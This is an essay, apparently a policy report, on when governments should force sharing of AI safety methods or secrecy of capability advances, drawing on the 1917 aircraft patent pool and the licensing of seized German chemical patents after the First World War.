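# Compelled sharing and compelled secrecy for AI safety methods and capability advances

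## What it means to force sharing or secrecy

Governments can make inventors share a technique with competitors, or forbid them to disclose it. The United States has done both, often in wartime. In 1917 it pressed aircraft makers into a patent pool, an agreement by which several owners license their patents to one another on common terms. During the Second World War it ordered thousands of patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. For artificial intelligence, the questions are when a government should make companies share their safety methods and when it should make them keep capability advances secret. Safety methods are techniques that make an AI system more likely to behave as intended (alignment methods are one kind) or make its failures easier to detect. Capability advances are techniques or results that let a system do more, or do the same with less computing power.

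Both questions are pressing because the same few companies hold the best safety methods and the most dangerous capability advances. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are usually the first to see what those models can do and how they fail. In a joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These findings prompted that month's request for a pause in AI code-breaking research. The two companies reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. Frontier developers also have safety knowledge that their rivals could use. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists alignment methods, evaluation metrics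 and reports of near-misses among the things they might exchange.

### Patents, trade secrets and know-how

A patent is a bargain in which the inventor tells the public how an invention works, and the state lets the inventor exclude everyone else from using it for a limited time, today generally twenty years from the application. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), the US Supreme Court reasoned that the prospect of exclusivity encourages people to risk the cost of research, and it assumed that disclosure stimulates further inventions by others. The application has to explain how to make and use the invention fully enough for a person skilled in the field to repeat it. The patent holder can exclude even people who discover the same technique independently.

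A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only as long as its owner keeps it confidential. It can be a formula, a manufacturing process or a list of customers. It need not be new in the sense that patent law requires, and its protection has no fixed term, but that protection is narrower than a patent's. As the Court explained, an owner has a claim against an employee who breaks a confidence, or a rival who steals the information or spies on a plant from the air, but not against a rival who finds the technique independently or buys the product and works backward to the process. Failures can be trade secrets too. WIPO, the United Nations' agency for intellectual property, notes in its guide that competitors who learn what did not work save themselves the effort of trying it. An AI company's records of unsuccessful training runs seem to fit that description well.

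Know-how is the practical knowledge needed to make a technique work, much of which people have never written down. It overlaps with trade secrets, since a confidential manual is both. But nobody can hand over the unwritten part in a file. *New and Heightened Public-Private Quid Pro Quos*, a book chapter on disclosure by private innovators, argues that such knowledge moves best through direct contact between the people who have it and those who want to use it.

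These distinctions matter because a compulsory licence covers only the patent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), which lets the European Commission grant such licences in a crisis, defines one as an authorisation to use a protected invention without the right holder's consent. Medicines Law & Policy (2020) describes a patent as a "negative" right, a right to stop others. A licence lifts that prohibition, but others may still be unable to make the invention because another patent blocks them or the owner has kept necessary details confidential. The regulation's recitals rule out any reading that would oblige a company to disclose know-how or trade secrets. According to the European Parliament's *Compulsory licensing of patents in crisis situations* (2025), a summary of the law, the Commission may grant a licence only in a declared crisis, when the supply of needed products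 requires the invention and voluntary agreements could not have secured access in reasonable time. The Commission must hear the owner first, and the licensee must pay the owner an amount that the Commission sets.

A compulsory patent licence cannot apply to an AI safety method if the company never applies for a patent on it. Secrecy is often more attractive than patenting because a training technique that a developer uses only internally is hard for outsiders to reconstruct from the finished product.

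### The instruments, from mild to severe

Licences are one instrument among several. On the sharing side there are four, in rising order of severity:

- Permission to cooperate assures competitors that they may exchange certain information without breaking antitrust law, and leaves it to them whether to do so.
- A duty to report makes a company give information to a regulator, as the EU's AI Act does for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, though the regulator need not pass it on to rivals.
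- A compulsory licence lets others use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually for a set fee.
- A forced transfer of know-how makes the owner teach the technique, by handing over documents, training the recipient's staff or lending its own.

The secrecy side has five:

- A request asks a company or a researcher to hold something back, with no formal penalty for refusing.
- A publication review makes researchers submit their work to a government office before they publish it.
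- An export control makes the holder of a technology get a licence before passing it to foreigners.
- A secrecy order forbids a patent applicant to disclose the invention and suspends the grant of the patent.
- Classification from birth makes a whole category of knowledge secret from the moment anyone produces it, before an official has looked at it, and American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons in this way.

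Even the mildest of these is disputed. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter AI companies from working together on safety, whether or not the fear is well founded. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement among AI firms to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection, or whether existing law is enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

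When a company is forced to share know-how, officials cannot easily tell whether it is really complying. The American Antitrust Institute (2018) made this point about orders that require a drug maker to help another company set up its own production. The institute thought it unrealistic to expect antitrust lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission to judge whether the technical help was complete. The drug maker also had to keep helping for years with no continuing reward. An AI developer under such an order would be in much the same position, and could appear to hand over a method in full while leaving out the small adjustments that make it work.

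Export controls can apply to ordinary research inside the United States. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* explains that passing controlled technical information to a foreign person there counts as a "deemed export". The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) makes a large exemption from the main set of rules for technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The SUNY Research Foundation's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions* warns that a university can lose this exemption by accepting a sponsor's right to review papers before publication. Ordinary export controls therefore restrict private transfers more than open science, and a government that wants to stop publication needs a stronger measure.

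In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls to AI models for the first time. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) traces its likely basis to the department's power to inform a company privately that it needs a licence. The department had used this power regularly for semiconductors, though never so broadly. The restriction covered access to finished models, and it is much less clear whether the same power would work as well against a bare idea, which a person can carry in their head. Vermeer (2024),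 in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes from four earlier technologies that knowledge is far harder to govern than physical things. In his account, classification and intellectual property law are often necessary for governing knowledge but not sufficient.

### The case for each power, and the case against

The argument for forced sharing starts from the fact that a developer gets only part of the benefit of making its AI system safer. Suppose a safety method costs a developer 10 million dollars to work out, saves that developer 6 million, and saves everyone else 20 million. The total savings exceed the cost, so society should want the method, but a developer that counts only its own savings will not pay for it. Even if the method already exists, the developer may keep it from rivals to protect an advantage, although another company could use it at little extra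 cost. Safety methods therefore spread too little, and companies may invent too few of them.

There is reason to think that AI fits this pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research consists mostly of ideas, which leak to others more readily than other assets, and that its costs come at the start. The paper expresses a strong suspicion that exploratory research is undersupplied, but grants that much safety work only marginally improves established techniques. The theory does not predict too little investment everywhere, however. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a company that supplies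 a language model to several competing firms. In the model, competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of what it spends. Frontier developers are mostly in the supplier's position.

The basic objection to forced sharing is that it weakens the incentive to invent. If the developer in the example expects to be forced to give the method away, the 6 million it hoped to save may shrink, since part of that sum could come from customers who preferred the safer product. It then has even less reason to spend the 10 million. A fee can restore the incentive if someone can work out the right amount. Benefits to outsiders are also the standard argument for public research grants. They give a government as good a reason to pay for safety research as to seize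 the results, so anyone who favours compulsion has to explain why payment would not be enough.

Forced secrecy has a similar rationale, but it addresses harms to others rather than benefits. A researcher who publishes a dangerous technique gets the credit, and perhaps a patent or a better job. If someone then uses the technique in an attack, the losses fall on people who had no say in the publication. Left to themselves, researchers may therefore publish some things they would keep secret if they had to bear all the harm.

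But open knowledge has value to everyone else. Secrecy slows follow-on invention, which builds on earlier inventions, and can take away the inventor's reward as well as the right to publish. It also slows defence, because people cannot repair a weakness they have not heard of. The economist Daniel Gross, who studied American secrecy orders in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), notes that secrecy may benefit some firms. A company that already leads its field can no longer see what its rivals are doing, but they cannot see its work either, which may protect its lead.

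Independent discovery also limits what secrecy orders can achieve. An order binds only the people who receive it, so if a foreign laboratory is about to find the same technique, the order achieves a short delay at most. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on this argument when they write, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an obvious interest in that conclusion. The argument also supports less than it may seem to, because they are defending their freedom to do the research while withholding the methods themselves. A government could reasonably stop either research or publication without stopping the other.

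### How researchers measure the effects

These arguments all depend on quantities, such as how much invention falls when the state forces a licence or how much follow-on work a secrecy order prevents. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the licence or order, so several studies of the historical cases estimate it with a method called difference-in-differences.

Take an invented example. A government forces the owners of patents in one branch of chemistry to license them, and the number of new inventions there goes from 100 a year to 180. The rise of 80 cannot all be credited to the licences, since chemistry may have been growing anyway. In a similar branch that the government left alone, inventions went from 80 to 120 over the same years, a rise of 40. The researcher subtracts the second rise from the first:

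(180 − 100) − (120 − 80) = 40

The estimated effect is 40 extra inventions a year. Comparing each branch with its own past removes lasting differences between the branches, and subtracting one branch's rise from the other's removes the effect of anything that influenced both, such as a war or a boom.

The result depends on the assumption that, without the licences, the two branches would have grown in parallel. It also depends on whether "parallel" means growing by the same number or by the same percentage. If it means the same percentage, the first branch would have reached 150 without the licences, and the estimated effect drops to 30. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in the years before the policy. That helps, but officials tend to pick important fields, and growth in those fields may have been about to speed up or slow down for reasons unrelated to the policy.

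One remedy is a placebo group, meaning cases that went through the same selection but were not treated. To study secrecy orders, Gross used patent applications that officials had evaluated for secrecy and decided not to restrict. If a later decline were caused by the kind of invention officials choose to evaluate, rather than by the orders themselves, it should appear in this group too.

Movement between the groups is harder to deal with. If the licences in the example led inventors to leave the second branch for the first, every ten inventions that merely moved would add twenty to the estimate, because the first branch would gain ten and the second would lose ten. Researchers also have to decide what to count. The number of patents, or of later patents that cite them, is a reasonable measure of invention, but researchers need other evidence to judge whether secrecy kept a technique from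 an enemy.

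## The American aircraft patent pool of 1917

The records show fairly clearly how officials pressured the aircraft industry to form the 1917 pool. In the usual account, the industry had locked itself in a patent fight that only the government could end, but scholars still dispute whether there was a deadlock.

### The Wright patent and the dispute with Curtiss

Orville and Wilbur Wright first flew in 1903 with a mechanism that twisted the wingtips in opposite directions, which let the pilot keep the aeroplane level from side to side. Their 1906 patent claimed every system that shifted the outer edges of the wings in this way. Glenn Curtiss, a motorcycle builder who had joined Alexander Graham Bell's flying experiments, got the same result in 1908 with wing flaps. The Wrights sued him in 1909, arguing that their patent covered flaps too. Bittlingmayer (1988), in *Property Rights, Progress,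 and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*, notes that all aeroplanes had flaps by 1915, so the outcome of the suit mattered to the whole industry.

The Wrights won in court but did not gain control of the market. A district court ordered Curtiss to stop in January 1910, but the order lapsed within months while he appealed. When an appeals court upheld the Wrights' claim in January 1914, Curtiss turned to W. Benton Crisp, a lawyer who had defended Henry Ford against a patent on the automobile. On Crisp's advice, Curtiss made a small change to the flap controls, so the Wright company had to begin a new suit, and Curtiss kept building aeroplanes.

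Orville Wright, the surviving brother, sold the company and its patent to New York investors in October 1915. They paid between $250,000 and $500,000 for the patent, according to *The Patent Pool*, a history on a website about the brothers. The firm became Wright-Martin after a merger. On 18 December 1916 it wrote to all the major American makers and asked for 5% of the cost of each new aeroplane, with a minimum of $10,000 a year.

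The $10,000 annual minimum was harsher on small firms than the 5% rate. A company had to sell $200,000 worth of aeroplanes a year before 5% came to $10,000, so a firm with sales of $50,000 would have owed a fifth of its revenue. At its 1915 sales of $6 million, Curtiss would have owed 5%, or about $300,000.

### The threat of condemnation and the promise of orders

The armed forces feared that the makers would pass the fee on to them. In January 1917 the secretaries of war and the navy asked for a settlement, and Franklin D. Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, put the problem to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. Congress had created this committee in 1915 to direct research on flight. It had no authority over the aircraft business, but Charles Walcott, who headed its executive committee, wrote to President Wilson on 5 February that makers had greatly raised their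 prices. He named the Wright patent as the largest cause of the trouble and suggested that the government secure the patents "by purchase or condemnation".

Condemnation is the forced sale of private property to the state for public use, such as land for roads. Congress granted this power within weeks. A clause in the naval spending act of 4 March 1917 let the two secretaries acquire any basic patent they considered necessary for making aircraft, for civil as well as government purposes, and provided $1 million for the purchases. On 23 March the committee proposed a patent pool with a royalty of 1.25%, a quarter of what Wright-Martin had asked. The makers resisted at first, but Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June, two months after the United States entered the war, and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars. Other large makers followed in July. The Manufacturers Aircraft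 Association, which ran the pool, was formed on 24 July 1917, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a conference paper on the pool's politics.

The pool was voluntary in that a maker could refuse to sign, but Wright-Martin had little to gain by refusing. The government could condemn the patent and leave the company to argue about the price. It could also use the invention without permission, because a 1910 statute let a patent owner sue the government for money but not make it stop. Wright-Martin also wanted orders from the government, which had become almost the industry's only customer. *The Anti-Commons Revisited* (Barnett, 2016) puts military purchases at about 94% of aircraft sales in 1917 and concludes that the government could wait for the lawsuits to end but the patent owners could not.

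The threat of condemnation was enough in 1917, and it worked again the following year. After newspapers attacked the royalty as too generous, the Secretary of the Navy reminded the association that Congress had provided money for a compulsory purchase, and in April 1918 the association accepted half the original rate. The government later tried to avoid paying even the reduced royalty by giving work to firms outside the association. The association sued in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the United States, and won.

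### The terms

Any responsible manufacturer could join by paying $1,000 and licensing all its aeroplane patents, present and future, to the other members. The pool began with 130 patents on aircraft structures. Members paid $200 for each aeroplane they built: $135 to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association for its expenses. Payments to Wright-Martin would end when they reached $2 million or when the Wright patent expired, whichever came first. Curtiss would then receive $175 per aeroplane until it had received $2 million in total or its 1916 patent expired.

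The number of aeroplanes needed to reach the Wright cap at the original rate was

$2,000,000 ÷ $135 ≈ 14,800

American makers delivered 13,844 aircraft between April 1917 and November 1918, according to the official history of the advisory committee, published by NASA (2024). At $135 each, those would have brought Wright-Martin about $1.87 million, nearly enough to reach the cap. At the halved rate, reaching it would have taken about 29,600 aircraft.

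According to Bittlingmayer, Wright-Martin had earlier demanded $1,000 per aeroplane and in some cases got it. The pool paid the company less than a seventh of that, even before the 1918 cut. Still, $2 million was at least four times what the investors had paid for the patent in 1915. They had bought it before anyone could count on American war orders, and much of the difference was a windfall from the war.

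Members could use patents that other members acquired later without paying, unless a board of arbitration found that the invention was a striking advance. The agreement defined this loosely. An invention could qualify if it performed a function new to the field, if it was "a radical departure from previous practice", or if it had cost enough to justify a payment. The association's directors chose one arbitrator, the member making the claim chose another, and those two chose the third. Members could not appeal to the courts. They could withdraw from the pool, but the patents they had already contributed stayed in it, so a company could not join to use its rivals' inventions and then leave with its own.

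The arbitrators awarded payment sparingly. The pool held 750 patents by 1935, and between 1929 and 1935 members asked for payment on 159 of them. The arbitrators refused 87 claims and awarded cash on 51, and the rest were apparently still pending. Royalties up to 1933 totaled $4.36 million. The Wright and Curtiss companies received $2 million each, which left $360,000, or about 8%, for all the other patent owners combined over some sixteen years.

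That division supports the complaint that the pool was a bad deal for small inventors. Critics called the pool an "aircraft trust", but the Justice Department declared it legal in October 1917. According to the official history, nobody ever substantiated the trust charge, but even the pool's keenest defenders could not deny that it favoured large, established companies over small private inventors. Companies without a licence could also still be sued over the patents. In 1920 the firm that then owned the Wright patent sued importers of surplus British aeroplanes and won injunctions that kept cheap foreign machines off the American market.

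### Had the patents blocked production?

Katznelson and Howells (2015) argue in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* that officials invented the deadlock. In their view, aircraft makers faced no patent barrier in a market that the government dominated, and the government used the story to win the power of condemnation and push royalties down. In a summary for general readers, *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press), they trace the usual account to letters that officials wrote in 1917 to persuade the president and Congress, and they find no facts in those letters to support the claim of harm. They put the Wright royalty under the pool at 1%, when Congress treated 5% as fair for an enemy-owned patent.

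The comparison of royalties is weaker than it looks, because the pool charged a flat fee. Wright-Martin's $135 was 1% of the price of a $13,500 aeroplane, but 2.7% of the price of a simple $5,000 machine. *The Patent Wars*, a short account of their findings, gives better evidence that the original demand was not outlandish. It reports that European makers typically paid more than 5% for aircraft patents and that the American military was paying 18% on machine guns.

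Barnett sides with Katznelson and Howells and adds evidence about the market. At least 23 new aircraft makers entered the industry in 1909, 64 in 1911 and 19 in 1914, all while the Wright suit was under way. In 1916 the military placed its first large order, for 74 aeroplanes, with Curtiss, and ordered none from Wright. Between 1909 and 1917 Curtiss sold the military 232 aeroplanes and Wright sold it 26. If Wright's patent had given it control of the market, it should have sold more. Barnett calls the entry of new firms steady, although the number fell every year after 1911. That fall could support the older account, but it began before the courts had settled anything in the Wrights' favour.

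Lack of money is a more convincing explanation than patents for the industry's slow start. From 1908 to 1913 Germany and France each spent $22 million on military aviation, while the United States spent $430,000. The Census Bureau counted only 16 American aircraft makers in 1914, which together built 49 aeroplanes. By the end of the war about 300 plants could have built 21,000 a year. The pool was formed just before most of this growth, but the war orders also arrived then. When the orders stopped, output fell from over 14,000 aircraft in 1918 to 263 in 1922. If patents had held production back, output should not have collapsed while the pool's licences were still in force.

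The best-known reply came from Matt Levy, a patent lawyer for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. In Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015), he read Katznelson and Howells as denying that Wright-Martin had ever announced its terms. He found a *New York Times* report of 19 December 1916 that listed the terms, with a subheading warning that many makers might have to close. The report quoted Wright-Martin's president as saying, "If they cannot pay the $10,000, they cannot make good airplanes." A trade paper, *Aero World*, called the terms practically prohibitive for most American builders. Levy also cited a 1914 newspaper that described American aviation as dormant since the ruling for Wright.

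Both sides wrote during a political fight over "patent trolls", companies that make no products and earn their money by enforcing patents. Levy's reply warned readers about articles that would appear as Congress returned to patent reform. Katznelson and Howells opened their summary with the Obama White House's campaign against trolls, and a reader's comment beneath it pointed out that one of them worked at a technology company. These circumstances may explain why both sides claim more than their evidence supports, but they don't settle who is right about 1917.

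Levy's newspaper reports show that the demand was real and that people in the industry feared it, but not that anyone stopped building aeroplanes. Barnett cites the same *Times* report without changing his view. But most of the evidence of a healthy industry comes from the years before December 1916, when Orville Wright was not trying very hard to enforce his patent. Wright-Martin's new terms had been public for less than two months when Walcott asked for the power to condemn. Production figures can hardly show what those terms would have done to small firms in peacetime, because nobody was subject to them for long.

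The makers' legal protection was also less secure than Katznelson and Howells suggest. A 1914 court decision had extended the 1910 statute to contractors, so patent owners could not sue a company for building what the government ordered. The Supreme Court ruled the other way in 1918, and Congress restored the protection that July. The protection did not cover aeroplanes sold to private buyers. Bittlingmayer reports that some firms hesitated to take contracts because they feared being sued, whereas *The Patent Wars* reports that makers repeatedly told the government they were ready to fill its orders. Some makers could well have been nervous even though the patent had stopped no one.

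The claim that patents had blocked American production before 1917 looks wrong. The argument that Wright-Martin's minimum fee threatened small makers is stronger. Even if it did, there were alternatives to a pool. Wright reportedly tried to merge with Curtiss in 1916 but gave up because the merger might break antitrust law. The merger would have ended the lawsuits without government pressure, but it would also have given one dominant manufacturer the two most important patents.

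### What the pool left out

The agreement covered aircraft structures but excluded engines and instruments. Bittlingmayer offers a plausible explanation. A wing or control system may depend on patents held by several rival makers, any of whom can hold out for more money. An engine is more likely to rest on one patent, or on a cluster of patents from one inventor, and aircraft makers often bought engines from a supplier anyway. American factories delivered 41,953 engines during the war, about three for every aeroplane, without a licence from the pool. Spare engines account for part of that ratio, but the figure still shows that an industry could expand enormously outside the agreement.

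The agreement gave members the right to use patented structures, but it did not require them to share know-how by giving rivals drawings or tools or sending anyone to teach their workers. Putting a technique to work involves much more than patent rights, as Curtiss's sale of its Toronto business in late 1916 shows. The company that took over the business for the British government received the machinery, drawings, patterns and jigs for the JN-4 aeroplane along with the patents. It also kept the chief engineer, who went on to modify the design. The American pool had no provision for such a transfer, though many of the aeroplanes the country needed in 1917 were of types its factories had never built.

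Joseph Ames, a member of the advisory committee, toured the American industry in November 1917, four months after the pool began. In a letter to a friend, he described his "feeling of depression" at the shortage of aeroplanes, mechanics and flying instructors. He blamed officials for insisting that everything carry the label "Made in America", and complained that they had rejected a solution he brought back from a mission to Europe. When the letter got into print, Ames apologised and agreed to retract it. His diagnosis may have been too harsh, but patent licences could not relieve the shortage of mechanics and instructors.

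### Did the pool slow later invention?

Katznelson and Howells point out that aviation patenting declined after 1917 and that aircraft sales barely grew for a decade. They offer the pool as a possible cause and leave the question to future research. The pool's effect is hard to isolate because the end of the war took away most of the customers at almost the same time.

One contemporary complaint was that some companies let others do the engineering. Hays (1955), in *The memoirs of Will H. Hays*, recalled that aeroplane makers without engineering staffs could use what other companies had developed for an entry fee of $1,000 and a royalty of $200, later $100, on each machine. He said Curtiss and Wright suffered badly from this until the industry agreed to protect "design rights". Consistent with this complaint, Hanlon and Jaworski (2019) found that aircraft body designs had little legal protection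 before 1926, and that once they had more, invention in aircraft bodies rose while invention in engines slowed. This is only indirect evidence, because it concerns designs rather than the pool's patents, but it suggests that aircraft makers responded to the chance of keeping an advance to themselves.

In March 1972 the Department of Justice (1972) sued the association and 20 present and former members, as it had earlier sued the car makers over their pact on pollution controls. It charged that the pool, under an agreement revised in 1928, had eliminated competition in research on patentable inventions. Donald Baker, a critic of such broad pools, described it the next year as "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". A company that can use whatever its rivals patent has less to lose by falling behind, and it gains less from getting ahead if they can use its patents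 too.

Bittlingmayer defends the pool. He starts by asking when a company would choose to share patents for nothing, and his answer depends on how much value ordinary licensing wastes. In his example, the owner of a patent collects three-eighths of its value to other companies as royalties. The companies that use it keep another three-eighths, and the last quarter disappears because some companies that could have used the patent will not pay the price. A company that joins a free pool gives up the three-eighths it used to collect on its own patents. On everyone else's patents it gains five-eighths, made up of the royalties it no longer pays and the value that licensing had wasted. It therefore comes out ahead as long as

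value of others' patents to it > 3/5 × value of its patents to others

This assumes that sharing a patent does not make it less useful to its owner. Companies with patents of roughly equal value would all gain by joining, but a company with an exceptional patent would not, which probably explains the special payments to Wright-Martin and Curtiss and the later awards for striking advances. The pool also saved a lot of bargaining. Without it, the first nine members would have needed 36 separate agreements, each setting royalties in both directions.

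To judge the pool's effect on new invention, rather than on existing patents, Bittlingmayer relies on signs that the industry stayed competitive. Douglas's share of the American airline fleet rose from zero in 1932 to 93% in 1944, then fell to 27% in 1965, while aeroplanes became far larger, faster and cheaper to run. Members could still compete on price, engines and inventions that they did not patent. From 1968 to 1972, he found, the pool took in only 121 of the 1,548 new patents in the Patent Office's aerospace class, or 7.8%. He concludes that the pool did not dominate invention even in narrow fields.

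The patent count does not refute the government's charge, however, because the share would also be small if members had stopped patenting inventions that they would have to give away. The changes in market share are better evidence, since they make it unlikely that the companies had agreed not to compete. But the companies could have competed over finished aeroplanes while doing too little research on the patentable parts inside them. Bittlingmayer declines to say decisively whether the savings outweighed any loss of invention.

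The government's case against the pool ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge enters as a binding order, so the government never had to prove at trial that the pool had slowed invention. Under the decree, dated 12 November 1975, the companies agreed to cancel the cross-licence and dissolve the association (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Supplementary Order*, 1975). The government had pressed their predecessors into the arrangement 58 years earlier.

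## German patents licensed to American firms after the First World War

The American government seized German chemical patents and offered licences for most of them to any qualified American manufacturer, whereas it pressed the aircraft makers into an agreement. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, found that American invention later rose in the fields where firms had obtained licences. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*, found that German invention rose in those fields too, even though Germans had lost the patents.

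German companies led the world in making complex carbon compounds, and they received 70% of the American patents granted for synthetic ones between 1900 and 1910. The British blockade then stopped the trade, and the last shipment of German dyes arrived in March 1915. The shortage worried soldiers as well as textile manufacturers. The Third Circuit's *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1925), a federal appeals ruling on the seized patents, explains that dye works could make TNT and poison gas with much the same materials, equipment and workers.

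### From wartime licences to confiscation

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act on 6 October 1917, six months after the United States entered the war. Section 10 (still in the U.S. Code as *Acts permitted; applications for patents, or registration of trade-marks or copyrights*) let any American citizen or company apply to the President for a licence to use an enemy-owned patent. The applicant had to be able to make the product and intend to do so, and the President had to believe that the licence served the public welfare. The Federal Trade Commission granted the licences on the President's behalf. Section 10 also let the President order an invention kept secret and withhold its patent until the war ended.

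At this stage the German owners could still expect payment. A licensee paid up to 5% of its sales into a trust fund at the Treasury. The owner had a year after the war's end to sue the licensee for a reasonable royalty, to be collected from the fund. If the owner did not sue, the licensee got its money back.

Two amendments in 1918 turned this licensing scheme into confiscation. The first, in March, let the Alien Property Custodian, the official who held enemy property, sell it as if he owned it. The Attorney General advised that this power did not cover patents, so the Custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, went back to Congress. On 4 November, a week before the armistice, Congress authorised him to seize them too. Palmer and his successor seized most of the chemical patents between February and April 1919.

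The former owners also lost their royalties. The chemical company Du Pont took a licence on three German patents in January 1918 and paid $61,884.98 into the fund. In 1922 the former owners sued for royalties from the period before the government sold their patents. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Farbwerke v. Chemical Foundation* (1931), holding that the Custodian had seized the right to royalties along with the patents.

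### The Chemical Foundation

In December 1918, in his first big sale, Palmer auctioned Bayer's American business, with about 1,200 patents, to the Sterling Products Company of West Virginia. He then realised that he had replaced a German monopoly with an American one, and that the buyer might sell the patents back to Germans after the war. He wanted a competitive chemical industry that the government could rely on in the next war, so he asked his staff for a new plan.

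With the dye makers, they set up a private corporation called the Chemical Foundation. On 10 April 1919 it bought about 4,700 patents, along with some trademarks and copyrights, for $250,000, or about $53 a patent. The negotiators had started from the roughly $50 it cost to obtain a patent, and nobody had tried to estimate what the inventions were worth. The Foundation had to license its patents to all qualified American manufacturers on equal terms and could not grant exclusive rights. It could pay shareholders no more than 6% a year. Any surplus went first to buying back the preferred shares and then to chemical research.

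A licensee therefore got permission to use an invention but could not keep competitors out. Moser and Voena describe the royalties as below the market rate, but the Foundation still collected nearly $700,000, almost three times what it had paid. It granted most of its licences between 1919 and 1922 and stopped in 1926. Moser and Voena count 727 licensed chemical patents and 326 licensed firms, while Baten and colleagues count 1,246 licensed patents. On either count, American firms never licensed most of the confiscated patents.

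The next administration thought the sale was corrupt. Francis Garvan, Palmer's chief investigator, had become Alien Property Custodian and president of the Foundation in March 1919, so he represented both the seller and the buyer. In 1922 President Harding had the government sue to undo the sale. Its lawyers pointed out that licences on a few of the patents had brought in $300,000 in one year, more than the Foundation paid for all of them.

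The Third Circuit rejected the charge that the dye makers had plotted the seizure. It accepted Palmer's uncontradicted testimony that the plan was his own. It also found that manufacturers saw little commercial appeal in buying patents they would have to share with everyone. The government lost again at the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), and the Foundation kept the patents.

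### The rise in American invention

The Patent Office sorts inventions into broad classes and then into narrow subclasses. Moser and Voena collected all 128,953 American patents granted from 1875 to 1939 in the 19 chemical classes where at least one firm had taken a licence. These classes contained 7,248 subclasses, of which 336 had a licensed patent. To measure the effect of the licences, Moser and Voena compared the change in patenting by American inventors in those 336 subclasses with the change in the rest, a method called difference-in-differences.

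After 1918, American inventors obtained 0.151 more patents a year in a licensed subclass than the comparison predicted. The average subclass produced 0.619 a year in that period, so the increase was

0.151 ÷ 0.619 ≈ 24%

Moser and Voena put the increase in patenting at about 20%, or about 40% without adjusting for changes in foreign patenting. The lower estimate amounts to some 51 extra patents a year across all 336 subclasses, counting a patent once for every subclass it belongs to. The increase was larger in subclasses with more licences and in those where the licensed patents were newer.

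Moser and Voena found no systematic difference in trend between the licensed and unlicensed subclasses before 1919, which counts against the simplest objection, that Americans were already catching up in these fields. The effect of the war itself is harder to rule out, because the war removed German competitors and so helped other inventors most in the fields that Germans had dominated. If the Germans' absence explained the rise, other foreign inventors should have gained too. But American patenting in the licensed subclasses grew by 0.087 patents a year more than that of other non-German inventors, and French inventors, who could not get licences, showed no measurable gain.

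These comparisons with foreign inventors do not rule out tariffs as an explanation. Congress put a five-year tariff on dyes in 1916 and kept chemical tariffs high through the 1920s and 1930s. The tariffs protected American makers but did not help French inventors, and they probably helped most where German imports had been largest. A test within a single product, indigo, is more useful because the whole trade faced the same shortage and tariff. Before the war, 90% of the indigo Americans used came from Germany. Among 843 patents that mention indigo, each additional licence was still associated with 0.027 more American patents per subclass per year, against an average of only 0.04.

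American firms also chose which patents to license, and they tended to choose fields where they were weak. Americans had produced 50% of the earlier patents in the subclasses where firms took licences, compared with 85% across all the subclasses where enemy patents were on offer. Firms might still have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and Voena removed the firms' choices from a second calculation by using the number of patents on offer to predict the number of licences. The estimated effect rose from 0.072 to 0.306 patents a year for each licence. They conclude that the main result is, if anything, too low. That is not certain, because the war and the tariffs had also removed a lot of competition in subclasses with many German patents.

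The result is weakest when each patent counts only in its main subclass. The Patent Office files many patents under several subclasses, and a quarter of those in the study had at least four secondary ones. Counting only main subclasses reduces the estimated rise in patenting in licensed fields to 8%, too small to distinguish from chance, although the effect of each additional licence remains statistically significant. The licences probably raised American invention, but the 20% estimate depends considerably on how patents are counted.

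### The know-how problem

Moser and Voena first detect the rise in patenting in patents granted in 1927, and it reached full strength only in 1931. Since the Patent Office took about three years to grant a patent, most of the extra applications were filed around 1928 or 1929, six to nine years after most of the licences. From 1932 the gain was between 0.246 and 0.595 patents per subclass per year, well above the average for the whole period.

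American firms had spent much of the interval learning to make products they were already allowed to make. The most direct evidence comes from the government's suit against the Foundation, the subject of *Patents, patriotism, and skilled in the art* (Steen, 2001). Moser and Voena, citing Steen, describe a 1923 test during the case in which Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried and failed to make a gout drug by following the German patent.

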